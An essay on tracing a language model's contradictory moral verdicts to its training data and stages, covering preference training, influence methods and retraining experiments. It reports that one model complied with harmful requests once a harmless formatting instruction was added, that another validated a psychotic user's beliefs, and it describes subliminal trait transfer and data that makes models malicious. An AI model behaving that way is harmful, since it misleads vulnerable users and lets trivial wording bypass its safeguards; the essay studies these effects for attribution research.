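Most people who describe the medicine case to a language model are talking to an assistant, so post-training may have changed the verdict they read. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* on demonstrations of good answers, and preference training often follows. In a common form, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the loss is

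L = −log σ(β [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of the stage, β is a constant that the developer chooses, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when r for the preferred response increases relative to r for the rejected one. If both responses condemn a theft and differ only in tone, the pair mostly teaches the model about tone.

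The model's verdict of "permissible" in response to the plea could come from any one of these stages or from an interaction between them. Forum text could have taught the model how strangers forgive a desperate parent, and later training on preference pairs that favor compassionate replies could have made it judge that way whenever a user sounds distressed. In that case, removing either the forum text or the preference pairs might change the verdict back to "wrong".

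### Moral directions before and after post-training

Models seem to learn some moral distinctions before post-training. The evidence comes from their activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. It used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

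For each foundation, the researchers ran about 200 short scenarios through a model and averaged its activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of mere convention, to get a list of numbers called a *direction*. The further a text's activations lie along the care direction, the more the model's representation of that text resembles its representation of the care scenarios.

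Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, the directions separated the labelled posts from the baseline posts. Some of these separations may have been slight, because the paper gives a lower bound of 0.55 for the chance that a labelled post scores above a baseline post, where 0.50 would mean no separation. The researchers also took each measurement at the layer with the largest separation, which favours larger values.

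Post-training strengthened the separation along the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral-7B, but weakened it along all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The decreases are less certain than the increases because Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the layer that worked best for the pretrained one. A distinction that had only moved to another layer would therefore look weaker.

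They also added multiples of each direction to the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions therefore influence the models' answers and are not just a by-product of reading moral text.

These findings do not identify a source, since a direction for sanctity could come from scripture, horror novels or complaints about dirty kitchens. Finding the direction in a pretrained model shows only that something in the pretraining data was enough to produce it. The foundations are also subjects of moral concern rather than verdicts, so a model could represent the medicine case as a matter of care under both prompts and still condemn the theft under only one.

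### Values at each stage of Olmo 3's training

A more direct approach is to give one model the same test after every stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports such a test on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The model's developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations of long reasoning, then on ordinary assistant answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

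Each of the test's 43,960 queries forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". Another model judged how strongly each of Olmo's answers favoured or opposed the two values. The researchers used these pairwise comparisons to rank all the values at each stage.

The ranking changed most during fine-tuning on assistant answers and during DPO. It changed less during fine-tuning on reasoning and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because reinforcement learning rewarded Olmo for answers that a program could check. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning and fell again during DPO.

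*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found instead that fine-tuning quickly set the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and that these stances depended on the dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning on real conversations with an earlier assistant raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama-3-3B by 0.38. A synthetic set of instructions raised it by only 0.01 and made supportive answers more common. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

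The reason seems to be that the preferred and rejected responses in those preference datasets usually took similar positions and differed in style. When Bhatia and colleagues had a model write pairs with opposite positions, DPO changed the stances substantially. DPO strongly amplified a position the model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards one it didn't. If the same holds for moral verdicts, preference training could turn a slight leaning towards leniency in the plea into a stable verdict of "permissible".

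### The refusal confound

Much of the change in Olmo's values followed its tendency to refuse requests. For some values, the test answers that favoured them most were consistently refusals. A model could favour "intellectual property rights", for example, by refusing a query. When DPO made Olmo less likely to refuse, all such values fell together. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude that refusal accounted for most of the change during DPO.

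The researchers then wrote new queries and model answers designed to avoid refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the refusal scores from the original test, though less strongly. Values also seem to change together for reasons other than refusals. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorts values into four groups by how a larger Olmo model represents them. For both Olmo models after DPO, this grouping fitted how values changed during fine-tuning about twice as well as an existing taxonomy did, though a second taxonomy did nearly as well as the grouping for the larger model.

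A model's tendency to refuse could easily distort a study of the medicine case. The exam question asks only for a judgment, but a parent who asks whether to take the medicine is asking for advice about a crime, so a model with safety training might decline to help. If the researcher forces both answers to begin with "In this case, the act is", the tendency to refuse may show up as a higher probability of "wrong" in the parent's plea. She would then trace what looks like a moral verdict to examples that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests.

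Moving the act into the past would help, because a parent who writes "I took it last night" is no longer asking for help with a theft. The exam question would need the same change. The researcher should also measure how often each checkpoint refuses requests unrelated to theft. If the verdict on the plea changes only when that refusal rate changes, she has probably found a change in caution rather than in moral judgment.

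### Why opposing examples fail to prevail

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also contains an objection to attribution itself. After DPO, Olmo had learned to validate the beliefs of a user with psychosis. The researchers scored the preference pairs by their contribution to this behaviour. The highest-scoring pair favoured going along with a request over refusing it, while the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. Every behaviour has a most influential example, so finding it doesn't explain why the examples that favoured the opposite behaviour had less effect overall.

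This is a strong objection to reading only the top of a list. Adding up all the scores answers part of it, but an ordinary influence function can't be used for this because its scores add up to zero across the training data. The researcher would need a method that follows the training stage step by step. Suppose the log-odds of "wrong" in the plea fell from 1.9 to −2.4 during DPO. A path-following method might attribute −9.3 to the pairs that favoured leniency and +5.0 to the pairs that opposed it, which add up to the total change of −4.3. She would know how much more the first group changed the log-odds than the second, but not why.

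The study's experiments suggest that one reason is the balance of the data. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of a set of conversations made it safer than fine-tuning on all of them. The model's starting point also matters. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 16,000 preference pairs, the values changed more than with the original labels. Olmo had already learned to be fairly safe from the demonstrations, and it was easier to reinforce this than to reverse it.

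Comparing the two responses in a pair can also give a wrong idea of how training on them will change the model. In one dataset about harmlessness, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what Olmo would have written, and training on the dataset made Olmo less safe. Similarly, a preferred reply might call the theft understandable while the rejected one tells the parent to steal whatever he likes. Training on that pair could make a model more lenient if it had been calling the theft wrong, even though the preferred reply is the stricter of the two.

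Because of such problems, Sun and colleagues propose a harder test of understanding, in which researchers predict how a model's values will change before they train it. They represented each example by its activations, its gradients or an embedding from a separate model, then measured how well the dataset's average aligned with each value. For Olmo's DPO stage, they report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes. Predictions for other models and datasets were mostly better than chance, but the researchers call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that the method mainly detected the change in refusal. A prediction about one moral verdict would need to succeed on cases that don't involve refusal.

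### Replacing an answer with a direction

Directions are more useful for finding sources when a researcher computes influence on them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the usual influence formula but replace the probability of an answer with

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the list of activations at one layer for a text x, and v is a direction for a trait. A document has a high score if more weight on it would move the activations further along v. The aim is to find text that taught the trait instead of text that shares words with one answer.

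The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning sets that can give a model a generally malicious character: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each set were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set, removed the examples with the highest scores for an "evil" direction, and trained again. They then used a language model to rate how malicious the fine-tuned models' answers were.

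Removing the high-scoring examples reduced the trait in all four sets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions in each. Conversely, training on a subset of the code set with high influence scores gave an "evil" score of about 10%, compared with about 1% for the whole set. For one answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

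Kowal and colleagues also tested faster methods that don't use gradients. The simplest multiplies a training example's activations directly by v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, but sometimes failed entirely on the maths set, where the mistakes don't resemble malice. On a real collection of assistant conversations, it gave the best results. Training on the safe 5% of the data it selected taught the model to follow instructions as well as training on the full set did. Concept Influence performed similarly to ordinary influence functions there, so its advantage may depend on the data.

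For the medicine case, v could be a direction for condemnation. The researcher would average the activations over answers that condemn various acts and subtract the average over answers that excuse the same acts. Each group should contain equal numbers of answers to exam questions and answers to pleas, or v would partly measure the difference between the two forms. The query would then be f for the exam question minus f for the plea. Unlike a contrastive query about two words, it could detect condemnation expressed as "immoral", "unforgivable" or a disapproving paragraph.

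A direction for condemnation might still include refusal or a stern tone. She could check by adding it to the activations to see whether the verdict changes, and by measuring how far ordinary refusals lie along it. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on malice, a broad trait that was strongly expressed in half of each fine-tuning set. Their tests do not show whether it would work as well for a much narrower judgment about one kind of theft, or on a pretraining corpus.

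### Traits in data that does not express them

Sorting examples by content assumes that the content is related to what the model learns. In 2025, researchers found an exception and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A model instructed to love cats continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers delete any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a second model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The second model sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

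If a lenient moral outlook could spread in this way, labelling documents as scripture, law or forum posts wouldn't reveal its source, and neither would searching for words about theft. Influence functions might, because they use gradients and don't require a document to resemble the behaviour. This matters because developers train assistants on a great deal of text from other models.

But Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's parameters and training a small addition to them. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a model that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when there was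 none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain a verdict that survives paraphrase and changes of system prompt. It is still a reason to keep the system prompt fixed when comparing checkpoints. If the exam question and the plea are given with different system prompts, the prompts might activate a learned trait, and researchers would wrongly attribute its effect to the difference in wording.

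### A stage-by-stage procedure

To find out when a contradiction arose, a researcher can measure the log-odds of "wrong" under both prompts at every checkpoint, starting with the pretrained model. The *gap* is the log-odds of "wrong" in the exam question minus the log-odds of "wrong" in the plea. The table shows two invented histories that end with the same two verdicts.

| Checkpoint | History A: exam | Plea | Gap | History B: exam | Plea | Gap |
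|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | −2.2 | 4.8 |
| After preference training | 2.6 | −2.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 5.0 |

In history A, the model calls the theft wrong under both prompts until preference training. The contradiction and nearly all of the gap appear at that stage, so the researcher should search the preference pairs for the source of the contradiction, not the pretraining corpus.

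In History B, the verdict on the plea flips during supervised fine-tuning, but the gap between the two prompts doesn't change. The demonstrations made the model more lenient under both prompts by the same amount, which moved the plea's score across zero. A search of the demonstrations could explain the added leniency, but the effect of wording was already present in the pretrained model. The researcher should therefore attribute the change in each stage separately and use the gap to decide which stage the sensitivity to wording came from.

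A pretrained model may not answer the question, which makes the first row the hardest to measure. The fixed opening words help because the model only has to continue a sentence. Bhatia and colleagues similarly added "Response:" to the prompts for their pretrained models. The researcher should use this plain format at every checkpoint, then repeat the test on the later ones in the usual chat format. If the gap appears only in the chat format, the format is part of the cause.

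The label "pretrained" is also imprecise, because it can include models that have had midtraining. Kowal and colleagues avoided the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B in their test on assistant conversations because it already followed instructions well, probably as a result of midtraining. Of the seven models that Yu and colleagues compared, it had the strongest moral directions on average, so those directions may not come from ordinary web text alone. Olmo 3's midtraining data is mostly synthetic, so the first measurement of that model should use a checkpoint from before midtraining.

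*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applies a version of this procedure to a different contradiction. After DPO, the earlier model OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but refused the same request without it. The checkpoint before DPO almost always refused both versions, so Xiao and Aranguri searched only the 378,341 preference pairs used in DPO.

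They subtracted the average activations of the old response from those of the new one to get a direction for the change, and did the same for the rejected and preferred responses in each pair. Pairs whose direction was similar to that of the change received high scores. Many of the top pairs favoured a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Removing 30,000 high-scoring pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by about 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Ranking all the pairs took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for a gradient method that found less effective pairs.

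The compliance rate started at only about 7%, so the model's usual answer never changed and the two versions would not count as a stable verdict pair. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can trace an effect of wording to one training stage and test the result by retraining. Ai2 says its open models offer the same advantage, because outsiders can change one component of training and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Repeating a preference stage also takes far less computation than repeating pretraining.

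But searching only one stage can hide an interaction between stages. In history A, the preference pairs might have made the model lenient only because it had already learned from forums how to excuse a desperate parent. Testing this requires four models, with and without forum text in pretraining and with and without the high-scoring pairs. Training for the two models without forum text would have to start from an early checkpoint. Suppose the pairs lower the log-odds of "wrong" in the plea by 4.3 in a model trained on forum text, but by only 0.5 in one that wasn't. The contradiction then depends on both the forum text and the pairs, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to either stage alone.

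## What would a clean, mixed or failed mapping show?

A direct test of the source hypothesis would combine techniques that researchers have so far used separately. A researcher would collect perhaps forty stable verdict pairs, score a labelled sample of the corpus for each pair, and add up the scores by source type to get the pair's *mapping*. She would then train new models, each without one source type. A mapping is clean if each verdict draws mainly on a different source type. It is mixed if only one verdict has a clear source, or if every source type supports both verdicts. It is failed if none of these patterns appears.

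### The experiment

The researcher should find the mapping with half of the verdict pairs and test it on the other half. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 models for parts that specialise in moral judgment. They found that parts tested on the same prompts used to select them looked more specialised than they were. Source types would likewise look more closely linked to verdicts than they are if the researcher tested the mapping on the same pairs used to find it.

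She also needs prompts without religious, legal or forum vocabulary. The exam question would lose words like "theft" and "unlawful", the plea would lose its forum slang, and both would describe a parent who takes medicine without paying. Liga and colleagues found that some features of the models' internal activity that seemed to mark moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". When a prompt ended in "is morally", nonmoral phrases, such as ones about a harvest, activated these features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, the features' activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level. If the model's two verdicts stop conflicting once the prompts are neutral, the contradiction depended on vocabulary, and she drops the pair from the experiment.

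As a baseline, the researcher also ranks the same passages with BM25, a lexical search method, and adds up the scores by source type. If BM25 produces the same mapping, shared words may be enough to explain it.

Shuffling the labels shows how much the source types would differ by chance. She keeps every influence score but reassigns the labels "scripture", "law" and so on at random, perhaps a thousand times, and checks how often the shuffled types differ as much as the real ones. She should shuffle the labels by website rather than by page, because pages from one site resemble each other. Even then, the test shows only that the labels are related to the scores, which could be because of layout or tone. To check for this, she can ask a non-moral question, such as whether the medicine is safe to keep at room temperature, both as an exam question and as a plea. If the source types separate in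 the same way as before, the mapping probably reflects the form of the prompts.

In the last step, she trains two models for each source type, one without that source and one without an equal amount of random text of similar length and word frequency. Including the original model, this makes nine versions. Dai and colleagues trained each of theirs from five starting points, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/32, when all five comparisons went the same way. If the influence scores predict one main source for each verdict, she has two predictions to test, and with six starting points the lowest possible corrected p-value would be 2/64, or about 3%. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 GPU-hours by the earlier rule of thumb, so the 54 runs would take about 22,500. A model this small may not give stable verdicts, in which case she would have to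 continue training a larger one from a checkpoint.

She should choose the attribution method before seeing any results. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. An honest researcher can make the same mistake. If 12 methods each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false clean mapping, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did.

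The researcher also needs to set the thresholds in advance. Liga and colleagues wrote down how they would interpret each possible result before giving any model the new prompts. Here, the researcher might count a source type as a verdict's main source if removing it weakens the verdict by at least 1.0 in log-odds, and by at least twice as much as removing any other type. The table applies this rule to four invented results. The log-odds of "wrong" start at 2.6 for the exam question and −2.4 for the plea. Each cell gives the change in log-odds for the exam question, then for the plea, after subtracting the effect of removing random text.

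| Text removed | Clean | Mixed: one clear source | Mixed: shared sources | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | −0.2, 0.0 | −0.3, +0.1 | −0.9, +0.8 | −0.1, 0.0 |
| Law | −1.8, −0.1 | −1.8, −0.2 | −1.1, +0.9 | −0.2, +0.1 |
| Advice forums | +0.1, +2.1 | 0.0, +0.3 | −0.8, +1.2 | 0.0, +0.2 |
| Academic philosophy | −0.1, +0.2 | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.7, +0.7 | 0.0, −0.1 |

In the clean column, removing law weakens "wrong" in the exam question, and removing forums weakens "permissible" in the plea. The log-odds end at 0.8 and −0.3, so neither verdict flips. Removing a verdict's main source therefore need not reverse the verdict.

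### A clean mapping

A clean mapping would support the claim that the model inherited its verdicts from distinct sources only if it passed the vocabulary controls and the retraining test. If legal passages score highest for "wrong", but no longer do when "stealing" becomes "taking without paying", the scores were tracking the word "stealing". If legal passages still score highest after that change, but retraining without legal text changes the verdict no more than retraining without random text does, then a model can evidently learn the same verdict without legal text.

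The effect should also be fairly specific. If removing legal text made the model hedge on every question, the shift in its verdict on theft would mean little. But some spillover is normal. When Dai and colleagues removed the influential text for one grammatical phenomenon, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points on other phenomena in the same category and 0.4 points on those in different categories. Removing legal text might similarly affect verdicts on trespass or fraud.

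Even a mapping that passed all these tests would not show whether the sources disagree about principles. In legal writing, judges might condemn the theft because they assume that the parent could have gone to a hospital or a charity, while forum users might excuse it because they assume that she had already tried. Evidence could settle that disagreement, because it is about facts rather than *incommensurable* premises, which have no common standard for weighing them. To test for this, the researcher could state in both prompts that every hospital and charity had refused to help. If both answers became "permissible", the model's contradiction would have depended on factual assumptions about the case.

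A clean mapping would not show that the model has learned a tradition's reasons for its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations may be inadequate because they focus mainly on whether a model's moral judgments match human ones. Matching a verdict to its source has the same limitation. A model could learn from law reports that "wrong" tends to follow "took without paying" without learning why. The legal defence of necessity generally requires an urgent danger and no lawful way to avoid it. A model that had learned the law's reasons should therefore judge the theft of medicine more leniently when both conditions hold, and more strictly when the pharmacy next door offers the medicine free. A model that condemned the theft equally in every version would have learned only the verdict.

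The mapping also has no bearing on which verdict is correct. If the model learned "permissible" from advice forums, that may make the verdict look less respectable, but Mill argued for a similar conclusion, and the source of the model's answer doesn't affect the strength of his argument.

### A mixed mapping

In the second column of the table, the exam verdict depends on law but the plea has no clear source, which would support half of the hypothesis. The plea might instead come from post-training. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that pretraining pushes models towards the dominant moral views in their corpora, and that later training on human preferences biases them towards avoiding harm and being fair. The paper offers this only as a likely explanation. If it is right, legal text could have taught the model to condemn the theft, while raters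 who disliked harsh replies taught it to excuse a desperate parent. Comparing checkpoints could test this.

In the third column, every source type supports both verdicts. Removing any of them brings the two answers closer together, so the model seems to have learned from all four that the answer depends on how someone asks. The hypothesis that each verdict has its own source would be wrong for this pair, although training data would still explain the contradiction.

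*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the closest published study of moral answers, reports something similar. The researchers gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in six languages. The models' judgments often changed with the language, but their reasoning changed less. When the researchers classified one model's explanations by ethical theory, utilitarianism was the most prominent in five languages and deontology in Hindi. Divine command theory, which bases right and wrong on God's will, was rare in all six.

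Farid and colleagues then used OLMoTrace to match answers from another model, OLMo-2-32B, to its training data. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were part of a verbatim match. DCLM, a web collection in the corpus, supplied over 90% of the matched documents for English, about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. They conclude that a model can form similar moral abstractions from different training text.

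This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A verbatim search for a Russian answer will find mostly Russian text, so the method was almost certain to find different sources for different languages. The analysis of ethical theories used Qwen-3.5-27B and the tracing used OLMo-2-32B, so the study does not show both halves of the pattern in one model. The matches were mainly in the reasoning, not the final decisions, and Farid and colleagues state that the matches do not establish what caused a judgment.

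Liga and colleagues provide better evidence that what a model learns from different sources may end up in the same place in the network. Their first example, which is close to the medicine case, is a model that completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with either "justified" or "wrong". They ask which of its *attention heads* (the parts of a network that bring information from earlier words to later ones) carry that preference.

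They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, and kept 227 that five human annotators had confirmed. In the moral pairs, one version is morally better, such as comforting a crying child instead of mocking one. Other pairs differ in prudence (inspecting the tent before a camping trip or forgetting it), etiquette (greeting the host or avoiding them), aesthetics or the use of evidence. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the worse version but copied in the output of one head from its run on the better version. The resulting change in the answer is the head's effect, *e*. Its share of the total is

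share of head h = |e_h| / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_n|)

where n is the number of heads in the model. The researchers had already selected ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in moral prompts. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' average share for moral judgments by their average share for the other four kinds, so a ratio of 1 means the heads contribute equally to both. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). The apparently moral heads were doing the same work for theft, tents and table manners.

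These heads also contributed to the models' preferences. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling all ten reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% in moral pairs and 28% in the other pairs. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, disabling them reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

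Models presumably learn about tents from camping guides and about hosts from etiquette columns. If judgments about tents and hosts use the same heads as moral ones, condemnations learned from scripture and from law may well share heads too. This is an inference, because Liga and colleagues studied the models' computation and not their training data. If it is right, any document that changes the shared heads, even a restaurant review, could affect both verdicts in the medicine case. The influence scores might then look mixed even if the model had first learned each verdict from a different source type.

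However, most of the preference in the researchers' own pairs remained without the ten heads, so other parts of the network could still hold what the model learned from one source. The models kept moral and other standards apart in some ways. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. The study covers short phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters. When the models had to choose between two labelled options instead of supplying a word like "good" or "bad", the heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models.

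### A failed mapping

If no source type stands out, the hypothesis may be false. The model could have learned both verdicts from one body of writing that condemns theft in general and forgives it in an emergency. But a failed mapping has several other possible explanations, which the researcher would have to rule out.

A mapping may fail because the method is too weak. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to tell whether the explanation failed or the influence estimates were wrong. If legal text had low influence scores but removing it changes the exam verdict, the estimates were wrong. Lexical search is also worth checking, since it beat influence functions in one of Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests.

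Wrong labels could hide a real pattern by diluting it. Suppose passages of academic philosophy have an average influence of +2 on "permissible", but only 15% of the passages labelled as philosophy really are philosophy and the rest have no influence on average. The measured average for the category would be 0.3. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would reveal the problem, and the researcher could recompute the averages from correctly labelled passages without computing new gradients.

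The relevant knowledge may also be spread over the corpus, so that other text makes up for a source type that has been removed. For a rule as common as the one against theft, removing legal texts might lower the log-odds by 0.2 and removing scripture by 0.1, while removing both lowers them by 1.6. The researcher would see this only if she removed source types in combination. Four types give 16 possible combinations, including the full corpus, and even removing all four would leave novels and newspapers in the training data.

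Generalisation is harder to rule out. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, removing the indirect evidence for a grammatical phenomenon did more damage than removing the same number of sentences that contained it. However, only five phenomena had enough such sentences for the comparison, and other sentences containing these phenomena remained in the corpus. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did (1.15 to 1.33 times as much by BM25), but it met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

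The moral equivalent of grammatical structure might be a story in which someone breaks a rule to meet an urgent need. Such stories occur in scripture, case law, forums and philosophy, so sorting by genre would split them among all four. The researcher could re-sort the same passages by the situation they describe. If a pattern appeared, the model's verdicts would have identifiable sources that do not correspond to genres.

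The contradiction may also have arisen in post-training. She can check this first by measuring the gap between the two answers in the pretrained model.

### How much a result should change one's mind

A failed result from a weak method is poor evidence against the hypothesis. Bayes' theorem shows how poor. Suppose the researcher considers it equally likely that the hypothesis is true or false. If it is true, her method produces a clean mapping 30% of the time, and if it is false, the method still produces one 5% of the time. These are invented rates, and anything other than a clean mapping counts as a failure. After a clean result, the probability of the hypothesis is

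(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 86%

After a failure, it is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

A clean result would therefore raise the probability that the hypothesis is true by 36 points, but a failure would lower it by only 8, because this method usually fails either way. The table gives the changes for other rates.

| Real mappings detected | False mappings reported | Hypothesis after a clean result | Hypothesis after a failure |
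|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

If a method finds a clean mapping 90% of the time when the hypothesis is true, a failure becomes strong evidence against the hypothesis. Even a clean mapping is weak evidence for it if the method produces one 20% of the time when the hypothesis is false. A researcher could reach roughly that false-positive rate without noticing, by trying four methods and reporting any clean mapping. If each method had a 5% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, her overall rate would be about 19%.

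Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions are independent. Three independent failures at the rates in the first row would lower the probability to about 29%, but three analyses that use the same mislabelled corpus would provide little more evidence than one.

A separate category for mixed results would need its own two rates, one for real mappings and one for false hypotheses. If both rates were 40%, a mixed result would leave the probability at 50%. A mixed result is informative only if the two rates differ.

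A researcher could replace the invented rates with measured ones by planting verdicts in the training data. She would insert text about 20 made-up acts, such as "velling", with each act's two opposing verdicts in different source types, and count how many of these mappings the method detects. For another 20 acts, she would spread both verdicts evenly over all the source types and count how many false mappings the method reports. If it detected 6 mappings in the first group and reported 1 in the second, the estimated rates would be 30% and 5%, but the 95% confidence intervals would be about 12 to 54% and 0 to 25%, too wide to be useful. With 200 acts in each group and the same proportions, the intervals would shrink to about 24 to 37% and 2 to 9%. The detection rate for theft is probably lower than for planted acts.

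### What each result would entitle a researcher to claim

The Bayesian calculation treats the hypothesis as one claim, but the experiment tests several. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about training data, each needing its own evidence. The table applies these questions to a clean mapping in the medicine case.

| Question | Evidence in the medicine case | What it would leave open |
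|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Legal passages have the most influence on "wrong" in the exam question, and forum passages on "permissible" in the plea | Whether more text of the same kind would matter in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | The top legal passages state a rule about property, and the pattern survives changes of vocabulary | Whether the model really depends on that rule |
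| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | The mapping from the first half of the verdict pairs predicts the influence scores for the second half | Whether changing the training data would change the verdicts |
| Does changing the data have the expected effect? | Removing legal text weakens "wrong" more than removing random text does | Whether the proposed explanation is right, and whether other models behave the same way |
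| How does the data shape computation? | A separately tested account links legal text to particular parts of the network and those parts to the verdict | Which data to use for the next model |

A researcher who has only influence scores can answer the first question, but only for the query and the data change she specified. The claim that the model inherited its two verdicts from law and forums needs evidence on the fourth question. Unlearning cannot fully replace retraining here. Matlin and colleagues regard it as a way to screen candidates, because suppressed behaviour can return when a model is trained on unrelated facts.

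If only the exam verdict had a clear source, she could claim inheritance for that verdict but not for the other. If the verdicts shared sources, she could say that all four types of text contribute to the difference between the two answers, but not that either verdict comes from a single type.

What a failed mapping shows depends on where it failed, because each question can be answered without the one before. If the influence scores show no pattern but retraining without legal text weakens the exam verdict, the first answer is unreliable and the fourth still stands. If the scores show a clear pattern but retraining has no effect, the researcher has found text that the finished model is sensitive to but did not need in order to learn the verdict. Matlin and colleagues recommend recording which question an experiment failed to answer, so that later researchers do not repeat the mistake.

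Nobody has the evidence to answer the fifth question for moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues connect parts of the network to verdicts, and influence functions connect documents to verdicts. A complete account would have to show that removing legal text from the training data changes particular attention heads or neurons, and that this change weakens the verdict.

### Would a mapping say anything about human moral language?

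MacIntyre's thesis is about people who argue with fragments of older moral schemes. A finding about a pretrained language model may bear on it because the model learns its moral language from text, most of it written by people. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* notes that large web corpora reflect prevailing social norms. If a pretrained model's verdicts depended on separate kinds of text, those kinds would have to convey different judgments of the same act. Scholars can show by reading that legal and forum writing disagree, but not which moral judgments would survive without legal writing. Researchers can at least test this in a model by removing legal writing from its training data, which they cannot do with a society.

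A contradiction could come from developers' choices about filtering, repetition and synthetic text rather than from how people argue, since a corpus also reflects those choices. Farid and colleagues interpret the differences they found between languages as patterns in model behaviour, not as evidence that communities have fixed moral orientations. Liga and colleagues likewise say that their results describe components of language models, not human judgment.

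Genre is also a poor substitute for the traditions MacIntyre has in mind. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* reports his view that modern moral philosophy consists of largely incoherent fragments of a premodern system. On that view, tracing a verdict to academic philosophy does not trace it to a tradition, since the same journals contain Kantian, Aristotelian and utilitarian arguments. A failed mapping would not be evidence against his view either, since a single forum post may mix several traditions.

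The case against treating a clean mapping as support for MacIntyre seems stronger. A clean mapping would be modest evidence that different genres in one corpus teach conflicting verdicts. MacIntyre could accept that, but so could critics who think that people disagree because they have different conceptions of a good life. His distinctive claim is that our moral language belonged to a project now lost, as Church Life Journal's *Alasdair MacIntyre Philosophical Ethics as a Service to Theology* puts it. Influence scores for a present-day corpus cannot show that an earlier, more coherent project existed.

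A comparison between periods would be more relevant. Researchers could train one model on text from before the Enlightenment and another on modern text, then count the stable verdict pairs in each. If MacIntyre is right, the older text should perhaps produce fewer. But much less writing survives from before the Enlightenment, and churchmen and scholars wrote a large part of it. The model trained on older text might contradict itself less only because fewer kinds of people had been able to publish their opinions about theft.
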